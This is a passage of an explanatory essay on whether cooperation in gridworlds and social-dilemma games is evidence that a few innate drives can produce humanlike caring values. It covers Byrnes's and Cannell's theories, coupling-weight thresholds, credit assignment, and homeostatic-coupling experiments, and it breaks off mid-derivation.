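# Do cooperation results in gridworlds and games test whether humanlike values come from a few simple drives?

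## The hypothesis and what it predicts

The compact value generator hypothesis is the claim that a few simple innate drives, plus general learning in a social world, are enough to produce humanlike values, including care for others. The name is a convenient label, since the people who hold all or part of this view have no common name for it. Most of them work at the intersection of neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI), and their interest is partly practical. If human kindness develops from a few simple drives, engineers might be able to give a machine the same drives and let it learn the rest.

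The hypothesis is that innate drives grow into caring values, given enough learning among other agents. An innate drive is a reward or reaction fixed before learning begins, such as relief from hunger or distress at another's distress. A caring value is a lasting motive to see another do well for its own sake. Much of the evidence is about prosocial behaviour, which is easier to observe than caring values. Prosocial behaviour means any behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever its motive.

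### Reinforcement learning, drives and games

Many of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program that acts is the agent. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that computes this number is the reward function, and the rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so that total reward goes up. In symbols, if r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, training raises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

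A gridworld is a small simulated world divided into cells, where agents move and act by simple rules. In the version in Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the state is the cell the agent occupies, and each action is a move north, south, east or west. Suppose a designer puts an apple worth 1 point in one corner and subtracts 0.01 points for each step. An untrained agent wanders. After enough attempts, it walks straight to the apple, although the designer never specified the route.

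In animals, innate drives play roughly the role of the designer's score. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work comes up throughout this debate, gives hunger as an example. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, that seem to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, rewarding the animal for getting food, and lowering its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Animals learn how to find berries, and people learn how to order pizza, because the circuit rewards getting food. The circuit itself doesn't specify how to do either.

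Many experiments on cooperation use a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In a simple example, two agents each choose to share or to grab. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both grab, each gets 1. If one grabs while the other shares, the grabber gets 5 and the sharer gets nothing. Grabbing scores higher whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both agents do better if they both share than if they both grab. An agent that plays a single round for its own points has no reason to share. If an agent shares anyway, care for the other player is only one possible explanation.

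### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

1. Existence: some combination of innate drives and learning produces care for others.
2. Compactness: the drives in question are few and simple.
3. Identification: researchers can find out what the drives are, precisely enough to write them down.
4. Acquisition: an artificial learner with those drives, in a suitable social world, would come to care in a humanlike way.

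Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), treats human social instincts as an existence proof that some reward functions do not lead to ruthless, power-seeking agents. That seems right, but the proof covers human brains, bodies and childhoods together, so it doesn't show how much of the result is innate. Byrnes also points out an exception among humans, that psychopaths can be smart and competent while lacking some ordinary social motives. This suggests that general learning ability alone does not make people care about others. A gridworld can add very little to the existence claim, because nobody doubts it.

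Compactness is a claim about what the genome has to specify, so the natural place to look for evidence is biology. Engineers could still contribute by showing that a few simple drives are sufficient. If a reward function with three terms reliably produced the full range of humanlike motives in some learner, three terms would be enough for that learner, whatever the human brain uses.

Identification has the least support. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that his account of the social drives needs much more work, especially data from brain wiring maps and other experiments. An essay in *Asterisk* magazine, sympathetic to Byrnes, says that his theory is far from validated in its details and that testing it would probably take brain-mapping megaprojects. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) notes that even for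 ordinary engineering tasks, the intended reward is difficult to write down and no easier to check.

Most of the simulated experiments bear on the claim about acquisition. This claim could fail even if the rest held, because a machine with a different learning algorithm, body or upbringing might develop different values from the same drives. Some writers argue that human niceness was itself a contingent outcome. Motives are also hard to measure. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes expects that a thousand different reward functions could produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires, yet the resulting agents might all act alike for a while because the same intermediate steps serve many goals. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and blogger who disagrees with Byrnes on much else, warns in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that people may not be able to tell from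 a capable AI's words and actions whether it is altruistic or selfish. If they are right, cooperative behaviour is weak evidence about motive, and it gets weaker as agents become better at planning.

### How a fixed drive can refer to another person's feelings

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns within a lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds circuitry that the genome specifies, including the innate drives. It supplies the rewards and other training signals that the learning part learns from. According to the Asterisk essay, this is how humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts even though their learning parts have largely the same structure. The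 essay also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This gives some support to the division, because we would expect it if the steering part contained a lot of special-purpose machinery. If anything, it also counts against a very short list of drives.

The division creates a difficulty, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. His example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. He feels stung because of an innate reaction in the steering part. But his concepts of Rita, politics and an implied insult are patterns of activity that his cortex learned during his life, in no predetermined place. The genome cannot wire "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to the reaction,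 because it cannot specify which neurons will represent that thought. Learning does not solve the problem by itself either, because a learning algorithm needs some signal of when it has got the answer right, and the source of that signal still has to be explained.

Young geese show how an animal might solve an easy version of this problem. A gosling follows whatever conspicuous object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like during those hours, and that each firing trains a learned recogniser on whatever the gosling is seeing. Training then stops for good, and the recogniser now picks out one particular goose. It sends its output through a fixed connection to the innate circuitry, which can reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes's later proposals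 reuse the crude detector, the learned recogniser and the schedule for when to learn.

Feelings are harder, since one animal cannot see another's pleasure as it can see a boot. The simplest proposal is that empathy needs no special mechanism. Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes at length in *Against empathy-by-default*, argued in 2023 that the brain learns a model that predicts reward from its own internal representations. "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" have similar representations, so the model should assign some displeasure to both. Any learner of this type would then have empathy by default, and evolution would only have had to adjust it. If Millidge is right, the social part of the generator is about as compact as it could be.

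Byrnes thinks the argument fails because learners correct such mistakes. When I eat tofu, I taste it and stop being hungry, but neither happens when my friend Ahmed eats it. A learned model that lumped the two together would make wrong predictions, and further learning would separate them. He grants that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug. A commenter replied that where the young depend on others to survive, others' wellbeing does predict their own, so the association could last. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that they should drop this one too. For artificial agents, the prediction is that care based only on a learned association between another's welfare and one's own reward should fade when that association stops holding and the agent keeps learning.

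His own solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* keeps the overlap between "my feeling" and "your feeling" but protects it from correction. It works in roughly this order.

- Innate detectors for faces, voices, gait and so on switch on a signal meaning that one is thinking of another member of the species. Learned predictors extend this to people who are not in the room.
- At other times, while a person is attending to their own body, another predictor learns which mental representations of feelings go with actual bodily states such as pleasure or stress.
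- When the other-person signal comes on, attention briefly leaves one's own body. The representations of feelings that are active at that moment are then the ones associated with the other person.
- The predictor responds to them as it always has, but its learning is off, so nothing corrects the "mistake". The steering part now has a usable signal that this other person seems pleased or upset.

Byrnes calls the result a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and is not yet kindness, since envy and gloating also require sensing how the other person feels. The social reward that follows depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy, and on momentary arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. A simplified formula for it is a × f × p, where a is arousal, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and p is the other person's apparent pleasure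 (negative for displeasure). Someone's suffering therefore feels bad if they are a friend and good if they are an enemy.

He says he is very sure of the learning/steering division, fairly confident of the empathetic simulations, and much less sure of this particular circuit, which he describes as speculative and oversimplified at best. He cites studies in which rats chose a path in a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they were on friendly terms with it. He notes that these results fit his circuit but don't require it, because happy rats might squeak in a certain way that other rats simply find rewarding.

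### Cannell's short list and Byrnes's long one

Cannell expects far fewer innate ingredients. His main candidate is empowerment, which measures how much difference an agent's choices can make to what happens next. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of the papers that introduced the idea, defines it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. It is often written as E = max I(A; S′), where I is the mutual information, in bits, between a sequence of actions A and the later state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. For example, a gridworld agent that must make one of four moves can reach four different cells from the middle of a room, so its one-step empowerment there is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it was, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. An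 agent that maximises empowerment will therefore move away from corners, and Cannell reports that simulated agents do move to the centres of rooms.

Cannell derives the drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun from this one quantity, as means of keeping options open. On his view, a child needs no innate status drive, because it finds out early that its parents' beliefs and moods have large effects on its world and so tries to influence them. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that children crave admiration from a remarkably young age, in situations where it gets them nothing. He adds that he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him. The two views predict different behavior in agents driven only by empowerment or curiosity. If status-seeking is learned as a means, these agents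 should develop it in a social world, and how much they seek status should depend fairly closely on how useful it is. If it is innate in humans, the agents should not seek admiration that gets them nothing.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about care than it appears. Cannell lists two exceptions that need more than empowerment to explain them: sexual attraction, and the mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism. In a reply printed in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he says that most of the complexity of innate symbol grounding is split roughly equally between the two, so the simplest part of his theory has the least to do with care. He also proposes the same general kind of solution as Byrnes, in which crude innate circuits fire at the same time as the learned concepts they correspond to, and the brain uses the correlation to connect them. In an online exchange with Byrnes,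 he said the altruism circuit is probably more fragile than the general learning system and may be difficult to scale correctly.

In an online exchange, Byrnes guessed that Cannell had about 5 separate innate social reactions in mind, while he himself expected something like 30. He meant both figures as rough estimates. He said he was very open to the possibility that the top one, two or three circuits would reproduce the most important phenomena, with perhaps 500 others contributing only subtle details. But he leaned sceptical, and gave eye contact and disgust as examples of reactions that seem to have dedicated circuitry.

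His later work comes somewhat closer to a compact set of drives. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) derives four kinds of reward from the single circuit described above, which give rise to sympathy for friends, the wish for their approval, pleasure at enemies' misfortunes and the urge to provoke enemies. The kind of reward depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself. He finds this elegant, but says there could equally well have been two, three or seven circuits for these behaviours. He also still expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared, among others.

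### Two ways to count

The argument over "few" and "simple" is partly about what to count. If we count only reward terms, the formula a × f × p is a single term, and Cannell's empowerment is another. But the formula becomes quite long if we also count everything someone would have to specify to make it work, including detectors for faces and voices to trigger the drive, predictors trained on the right inputs, a schedule that switches learning on and off, and some way to decide who is a friend. Byrnes mostly leaves that last part to other circuits that he has not worked out.

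Byrnes suggested that a complete description of the human reward function would probably take thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program in outline), and Cannell replied that this sounded reasonable. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds to thousands of distinct learned predictors, each paired with a signal from the steering part. Thousands of lines is compact compared with an adult's learned picture of the world, which Byrnes guesses runs to gigabytes, but enormous compared with the one-line rewards in most gridworld experiments. Individual detectors may also be simple. Byrnes says the innate human face detector really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

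A simulation can hide how much must be specified before a drive can refer to another's welfare. If a designer writes "subtract the other agent's hunger from this agent's reward", the program looks up the other agent's hunger in the computer's memory, and the reward seems simple because it has only one extra term. But the designer has already decided which object is the other agent, which of its variables matters and what that variable's correct value is. A brain has to work these things out for itself, which is the symbol grounding problem. An experiment of this kind may show what follows once a drive refers to another's welfare, but it cannot show that getting the drive to do so is easy.

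The social world also carries information, since a child grows up among people who already have norms, stories and a language full of moral words. Cannell thinks human values are almost entirely learned, mostly cultural concepts. If so, a few drives could produce rich values because the surroundings supply the detail. That would still fit the hypothesis, which includes a social world, but the choice of surroundings would matter as much as the choice of drives.

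### What "humanlike" covers

Helping is a small part of how humans relate to one another. The same upbringing that produces compassion also produces guilt, a sense of fairness, status-seeking, revenge and favouritism towards one's own group. Cannell and Byrnes offer explanations for these.

| Motive | Cannell | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | An innate empathy mechanism that relies on a learned understanding of other minds | A friend's apparent pleasure or displeasure feels good or bad |
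| Guilt | Regret that follows from empathy | Imagining a friend's disappointment or blame |
| Fairness and revenge | Innate anger combined with an understanding of other minds; revenge is planning while angry | Innate reactions; people can want revenge even when it wrecks their other goals |
| Status-seeking | Learned early as a way to gain control | A wish for admiration, from the compassion circuit, and a separate wish to be feared |
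| Favouring one's own group | Empathy that aligns a person with family and allies | The friend-or-enemy setting |

Few people would want all of this in a machine. In the exchange with Byrnes, Cannell said that an AI could do without the machinery of anger and justice as long as it had the equivalent of empathy. That may be so, but it would no longer reproduce the whole mechanism that produces human values, so the human case is weaker evidence that it would work. If Byrnes is right that compassion and spite come from one circuit, an agent that helps everybody alike has at most part of that mechanism, and nobody knows how that part behaves alone.

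In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can feel better by relieving it, or by looking away, thinking of something else, or deciding that the friend is really doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they sometimes look away, and he credits the wish for approval, along with anxiety and love, for holding their attention. On that account, an artificial agent whose only social drive is distress at seeing others in distress should help when helping is the easiest way to end its own distress, and leave when leaving is easier.

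## Theory: when the reward alone guarantees cooperation

In a small game, one can work out on paper which rewards make cooperating the best policy. A competent learner will tend to cooperate under such a reward. If the designer chose one, the agent's cooperation shows that it can learn, but gives little evidence about where care comes from.

The sharing game in the previous section is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. Game theorists call sharing "cooperating" and grabbing "defecting". Another common version gives 4 points instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator and keeps the other payoffs, which are 0 for that cooperator, 3 each for two cooperators and 1 each for two defectors. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), covered in a later section, uses these payoffs to fine-tune a language model. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal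 reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that they amount to a choice between taking 1 point for yourself and giving the other player 3.

### Adding the other player's payoff

Suppose an agent's reward is its own points plus w times the other player's points. The number w is the coupling weight. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it has a team reward, which is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. The agent's reward in each case is then:

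| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 0 + 4w |
| Agent defects | 4 + 0w | 1 + 1w |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3w ≥ 4, so when w ≥ 1/3. If the other player defects, the condition is 4w ≥ 1 + w, which also gives w ≥ 1/3. Above 1/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. The agent doesn't need to trust its partner, predict its partner's move or remember earlier rounds. With team reward, w = 1, so cooperating earns 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator, and 4 rather than 2 against a defector.

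The same steps work for other payoffs. In the usual notation, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also follows, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting

- against a cooperator, when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)
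- against a defector, when w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Cooperation is dominant when w is above both thresholds. These are equal in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game but often differ. In the original sharing game, with 5 points for a lone grabber, they are 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. An agent with w = 1/2 should therefore share with a grabber and grab from a sharer. Two such agents would tend to end up with one sharing and the other grabbing. An observer might conclude that one is generous and the other selfish, although they have the same reward.

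When both players receive the same team reward, cooperation is dominant only if cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does. This requires 2R > T + S for when the other player cooperates and T + S > 2P for when the other player defects. Willis and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a social dilemma, but some other definitions include only the first.

*Evolution of Cooperation* gives a biological form of the threshold, Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours altruism between relatives when r > c/b, where r is genetic relatedness, c the cost to the altruist and b the benefit to the recipient. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, r must be above 1/3, which is true of full siblings (1/2) but not half-siblings (1/4). The rule helps explain why animals might have innate drives to help their kin, but because it only covers which behaviour spreads,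 we can't use it to work out whether the drive is distress at a sibling's distress or just a liking for familiar smells.

### Cooperating for selfish reasons

A selfish agent can also have good reason to cooperate if it will meet the same partner again. Suppose w = 0 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. The discount factor is γ, so a point in the next round is worth γ points now.

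- An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ).
- An agent that always defects gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ).
- An agent that alternates, defecting first, gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a total of 4/(1 − γ²).

Always cooperating is at least as good as either of the other policies when γ ≥ 1/3. A more complicated plan can't do better, because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move. With γ = 0.9, always cooperating earns a total of 30, while the other two policies earn 13 and about 21. For other payoffs, γ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

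Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now and gives the partner 3. A tit-for-tat partner returns the favour in the next round, so the agent gets 3 points back, discounted by γ. A caring agent counts the partner's 3 points at weight w, and a selfish agent counts its own future 3 points at weight γ, which is why the threshold is again 1/3. If w = γ, a caring agent that never looks ahead and a selfish agent that does have exactly the same incentive to cooperate with this partner, so no amount of watching them play against it would tell us which was which. Reinforcement learning usually uses a discount factor close to 1, so a partner that reciprocates gives a selfish learner plenty of reason to cooperate.

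Foresight produces cooperation less reliably than a high coupling weight does. Against a partner that always defects, a selfish agent should always defect, whatever its discount factor. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choices. Willis and colleagues note that repeating a game endlessly adds cooperative equilibria but does not remove the uncooperative ones. Two selfish learners may therefore end up cooperating or defecting, depending on how they start.

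Research on the evolution of cooperation finds the same difference. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has two reasons to defect. Defecting lets it exploit a cooperator and protects it from being exploited by a defector. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, conclude that reciprocity weakens only the first reason, while kin selection weakens both. A coupling weight acts like kin selection here. When w is above 1/3, cooperating is worth more to the agent than defecting, even against a defector.

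### Telling care from foresight

Giving the game a known last round can separate the two. Suppose an agent plays exactly ten rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, with no discounting. It gets 30 points if it cooperates throughout and 31 if it defects only in the last round, because the partner has no chance to respond. A selfish agent should defect in round ten, but an agent with w above 1/3 should still cooperate. The selfish agent cooperates in 90% of rounds, so an average cooperation rate would hide the difference almost completely.

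If both players are selfish and plan ahead, cooperation should break down further. Each expects the other to defect in round ten whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis and colleagues find that, for this reason, a game with a fixed number of rounds needs as much coupling as a single round.

Another way is to replace the partner with one that cannot retaliate, such as one that always cooperates or has no memory. A selfish agent should defect and collect 4 points a round while the partner gets nothing. An agent with w = 1/2 should keep cooperating, since cooperating is worth 4.5 to it and defecting only 4.

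Both tests work only if the agent can notice the change and respond to it. After thousands of games against tit-for-tat, a selfish agent might keep cooperating with a helpless partner because it has never learned to do anything else. An agent that cannot observe the round number cannot treat the last round differently. A fair test would let the agent see the relevant facts and keep learning.

Passing these tests would be evidence that the agent's choices depend on its partner's payoff, but not necessarily that it cares about its partner. Willis and colleagues describe the coupling as a contract in which selfish players each agree to hand over a share of their future rewards, giving the others a stake in their success. A selfish player who keeps three quarters of its own earnings and receives a quarter of its partner's behaves just like an agent with w = 1/3. When the designer has included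 the partner's payoff in the reward, a pass mostly confirms that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for.

### How much coupling a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalize this threshold by adding α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when 3 + 6α ≥ 4 + 4α, so the selfishness level is 1/2. The total includes each player's own points, so it gives weight 1 + α to its own points and α to the other player's. Dividing the second weight by the first gives w = α/(1 + α) = 1/3.

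Willis and colleagues ask instead how much of its own reward each player can keep while cooperation remains the best choice. Every player keeps a fraction s and shares the rest equally. The largest s that meets this condition is the symmetrical self-interest level, which is 3/4 in this game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a weighted average of the two players' rewards. If β is the weight on the other player's reward, the threshold in this game is β = 1/4.

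| Source | Agent's reward in a two-player game | Threshold in this game | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apt and Schäfer | own + α × total | α = 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s) × other | s = 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | (1 − β) × own + β × other | β = 1/4 | 1/3 |

Papers that report 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 may therefore be describing the same degree of concern for the other player.

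The measures do not always agree, because Apt and Schäfer require only that the good outcome be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but foraging is safer. In the version Willis and colleagues use, joint hunting gives each player 4, joint foraging gives each 1, and if only one player hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager 3. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who expects the other to forage will also forage unless 3w ≥ 1 + w, that is, w ≥ 1/2. Willis and colleagues prefer the stricter standard because players may fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

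Some games need far more coupling. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level is infinite in their models of the tragedy of the commons, where users deplete a shared resource, and of firms competing on price. This means that no coupling weight w below 1 is enough. A weight of 0.4 makes cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma above but fails in those games, so we need to know the game to tell whether a designer has built in enough concern to produce cooperation.

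### More than two players

Adding players can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on who benefits. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises every other player's payoff by b. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which corresponds to a weight of w = c/(b(n − 1)) on each other player. With c = 1 and b = 3, the required weight falls from 1/3 in a pair to 1/30 in a group of eleven, because each act of cooperation helps ten others instead of one.

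Willis and colleagues also study a version where the cooperator's 3 points are divided equally among the other players. The necessary weight on each player is then 1/3 for any group size. The fraction of its own reward that a player can keep still falls as the group grows, because there are more players to share with. It is 3/4 in a pair, 3/5 in a group of three and 3/13 in a group of eleven.

The coupling can also be selective. In another of the paper's games, three players stand in a circle and each can help only the next one. If everyone must share equally with everyone else, players can keep only 3/5 of their rewards. But if each player has a stake only in the one it can help, they can keep 3/4 and everybody still cooperates, even though no player gives any weight to the group as a whole. The paper uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the arrangement that lets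 players keep the most, which it calls minimal reward transfer.

Selfish agents sometimes cooperate even when their rewards are not coupled. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest, a gridworld where apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left and never regrow in a patch that has been picked bare. Groups of two to four kept the harvest going in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate everything. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent keeps the whole benefit of each apple it picks but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and this part shrinks as the group grows. An experimenter who tested only groups of three might have mistaken the agents' leaving apples for later for consideration towards the others.

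### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

In a Stag Hunt, concern for the other player mainly affects which equilibrium the agents reach. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest experiment, joint hunting pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and the payoff for hunting alone varies. Suppose a player who hunts alone loses 2 points. If a selfish agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) and foraging is worth 1, so it should hunt only if p is at least 3/4. Under team reward, the partner's loss also counts, so foraging while the partner hunts becomes much less attractive and the threshold for hunting drops to 3/8.

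Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both players end up hunting. In their two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Being prosocial can also raise that agent's own payoff in the long run, so a designer interested only in that payoff might still make the agent prosocial.

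However, agents do not always learn to cooperate even when their rewards favour it. When Peysakhovich and Lerer moved the stag hunt to a 5 × 5 gridworld, making a single agent prosocial helped very little. The stag chased whichever agent was closer, and during early random exploration the two agents rarely stepped on it together. For much the same reason, the agents never learned to hunt in another version where the stag ran away.

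They also tested a game in which five players each choose how much effort to put into a project whose success depends on the lowest effort. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. This makes sense because if one player makes little effort, any extra effort by the others benefits no one.

### Why team reward can be hard to learn from

Team reward gives agents every reason to cooperate, but it can make it hard for them to learn how. Suppose ten agents share a team reward, and in each round nine of them each earn the team either 0 or 2 points at random. The tenth agent can add 1 point by making an effort. The total from the other nine varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the tenth agent will struggle to detect the effect of its own effort. The number of rounds it needs to do so grows roughly in proportion to the number of other agents. If it received only its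 own points, it would see the effect at once.

The credit-assignment problem is working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that agents acting separately cannot determine precisely what they contributed, and that this gets harder when they see only part of what the others do. One result is the "lazy agent", which does little and leaves the work to its teammates. An agent can become lazy without any wish to free-ride. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), once one agent has learned something useful, a second may stop exploring because its experiments disrupt the first agent's work and lower the shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that lazy agents also appear in teams of language models.

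Researchers who study incentives therefore have to deal with the learning problem too. In their gridworld study, Willis and colleagues first trained each agent alone, then gradually added the others, and only then shifted the agents' rewards in small steps from selfish towards team reward.

The learning problem complicates any comparison between team reward and an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes internally using a designer's rule. Under team reward, all the agents have the same objective, so if they fail to cooperate, the cause must be trouble learning or coordinating, not selfishness. If agents with an intrinsic reward then do better, the new reward may just have made the task easier to learn.

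Some successful fixes for lazy agents add no concern for others. In a task from *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four agents hunt two moving prey. Two agents are enough to make a catch, so under team reward the other two can collect points for doing nothing. The fix is to reward an agent for a catch only if it could see a prey just beforehand. An agent then gets nothing for catches that its teammates make elsewhere, so in a sense it has less stake in their success. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) uses the same general approach and reports better team performance and more capable individual agents.

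*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) is an even clearer example. It uses a language model's judgements to give each agent in a simulated rescue task its own reward. An agent gains reward when it turns towards the right target, and loses reward when its teammate makes progress while it does nothing useful itself. As a motive, this would look more like envy than care, but the reward is meant to make the agents better teammates.

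An innate drive could help a simulated agent learn in a similar way. If a designer makes an agent feel distress whenever a nearby partner is hungry, the agent gets a more immediate and easily interpreted signal than the team's total score. In a food-sharing experiment like the one in the next section, this agent might share more than an agent with team reward simply because it learned sooner what sharing does. To check this, the experimenter could give the team-reward agents equally immediate feedback on the effects of their actions, without adding further concern for the partner, and see whether the gap remains.

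## Experiments that write concern for others into the reward

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simulated agents a drive to keep their own energy steady, then tested what else an agent needs before it will feed a hungry partner. Many experiments put another agent's welfare into the reward, but this one is especially close to the compact value generator hypothesis because its reward imitates an innate drive. The idea came from studies of brown capuchin monkeys in which one monkey could reach food and shared it with another on the other side of a mesh.

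### Three worlds and four conditions

The simplest world has two agents, a Possessor with food and a Partner without. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1, and it stays Low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner cannot act. The episode (one run of the simulation) ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low.

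The second world is a gridworld with five cells in a row. The Partner stays at the left end and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to carry food across before it can PASS. Energy is now a number between −1 and 1. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves this range.

In the third world, a two-dimensional field, both agents can move, collect food, eat it and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food. Either agent may also have an accident that immediately drops its energy to −0.7, with probability 0.0005 per step.

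The agents' reward comes from homeostasis, the regulation of internal states such as energy to keep the body viable. The drive D measures how far an agent is from its preferred state, or set point. In the grid, the set point is 0 and D is the square of the agent's energy. In the food-sharing world, D is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3 when it is Low. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next:

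r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

β is a scaling constant, set to 100 in the grid. If a meal raises an agent's energy from −0.3 to −0.2, the agent's drive falls from 0.09 to 0.04 and it receives 5 points.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, which differ in what the Possessor observes and whose drive counts.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | D_self |
| Cognitive | Yes | D_self |
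| Affective | No | D_self + 0.5 × D_partner |
| Full | Yes | D_self + 0.5 × D_partner |

The names refer to a distinction in psychology between knowing how someone feels (cognitive empathy) and feeling it too (affective empathy).

### Seeing need was not enough

Sharing arose reliably only in the affective and full conditions. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times in the food-sharing world. In the none condition, Possessors rarely passed food and episodes stayed short. Observing the Partner's energy made little difference. With coupled drives, Possessors learned to keep both agents fed and episodes became long. The same pattern appeared in the other two worlds. In one run on the field, an agent fetched food for a partner that could no longer move and got it moving again. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) had already reported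 these results for the same worlds and conditions.

Observing the Partner's need did affect behaviour once the reward gave the Possessor a reason to respond to it. In the full condition, Possessors passed food mainly when the Partner was Low. In the affective condition, they couldn't see the Partner's energy, so they passed food very often and kept the Partner oversupplied. An agent that simply earned a bonus for every PASS, whether or not the Partner was hungry, would behave in much the same way. The full condition is therefore better evidence that the behaviour depends on the Partner's need.

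### Coupled drives are a weighted team reward

Neither paper includes the following derivation, but it takes only a line of algebra. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

r = β[(D_self,t + 0.5 D_partner,t) − (D_self,t+1 + 0.5 D_partner,t+1)]

and collecting the terms for each agent gives

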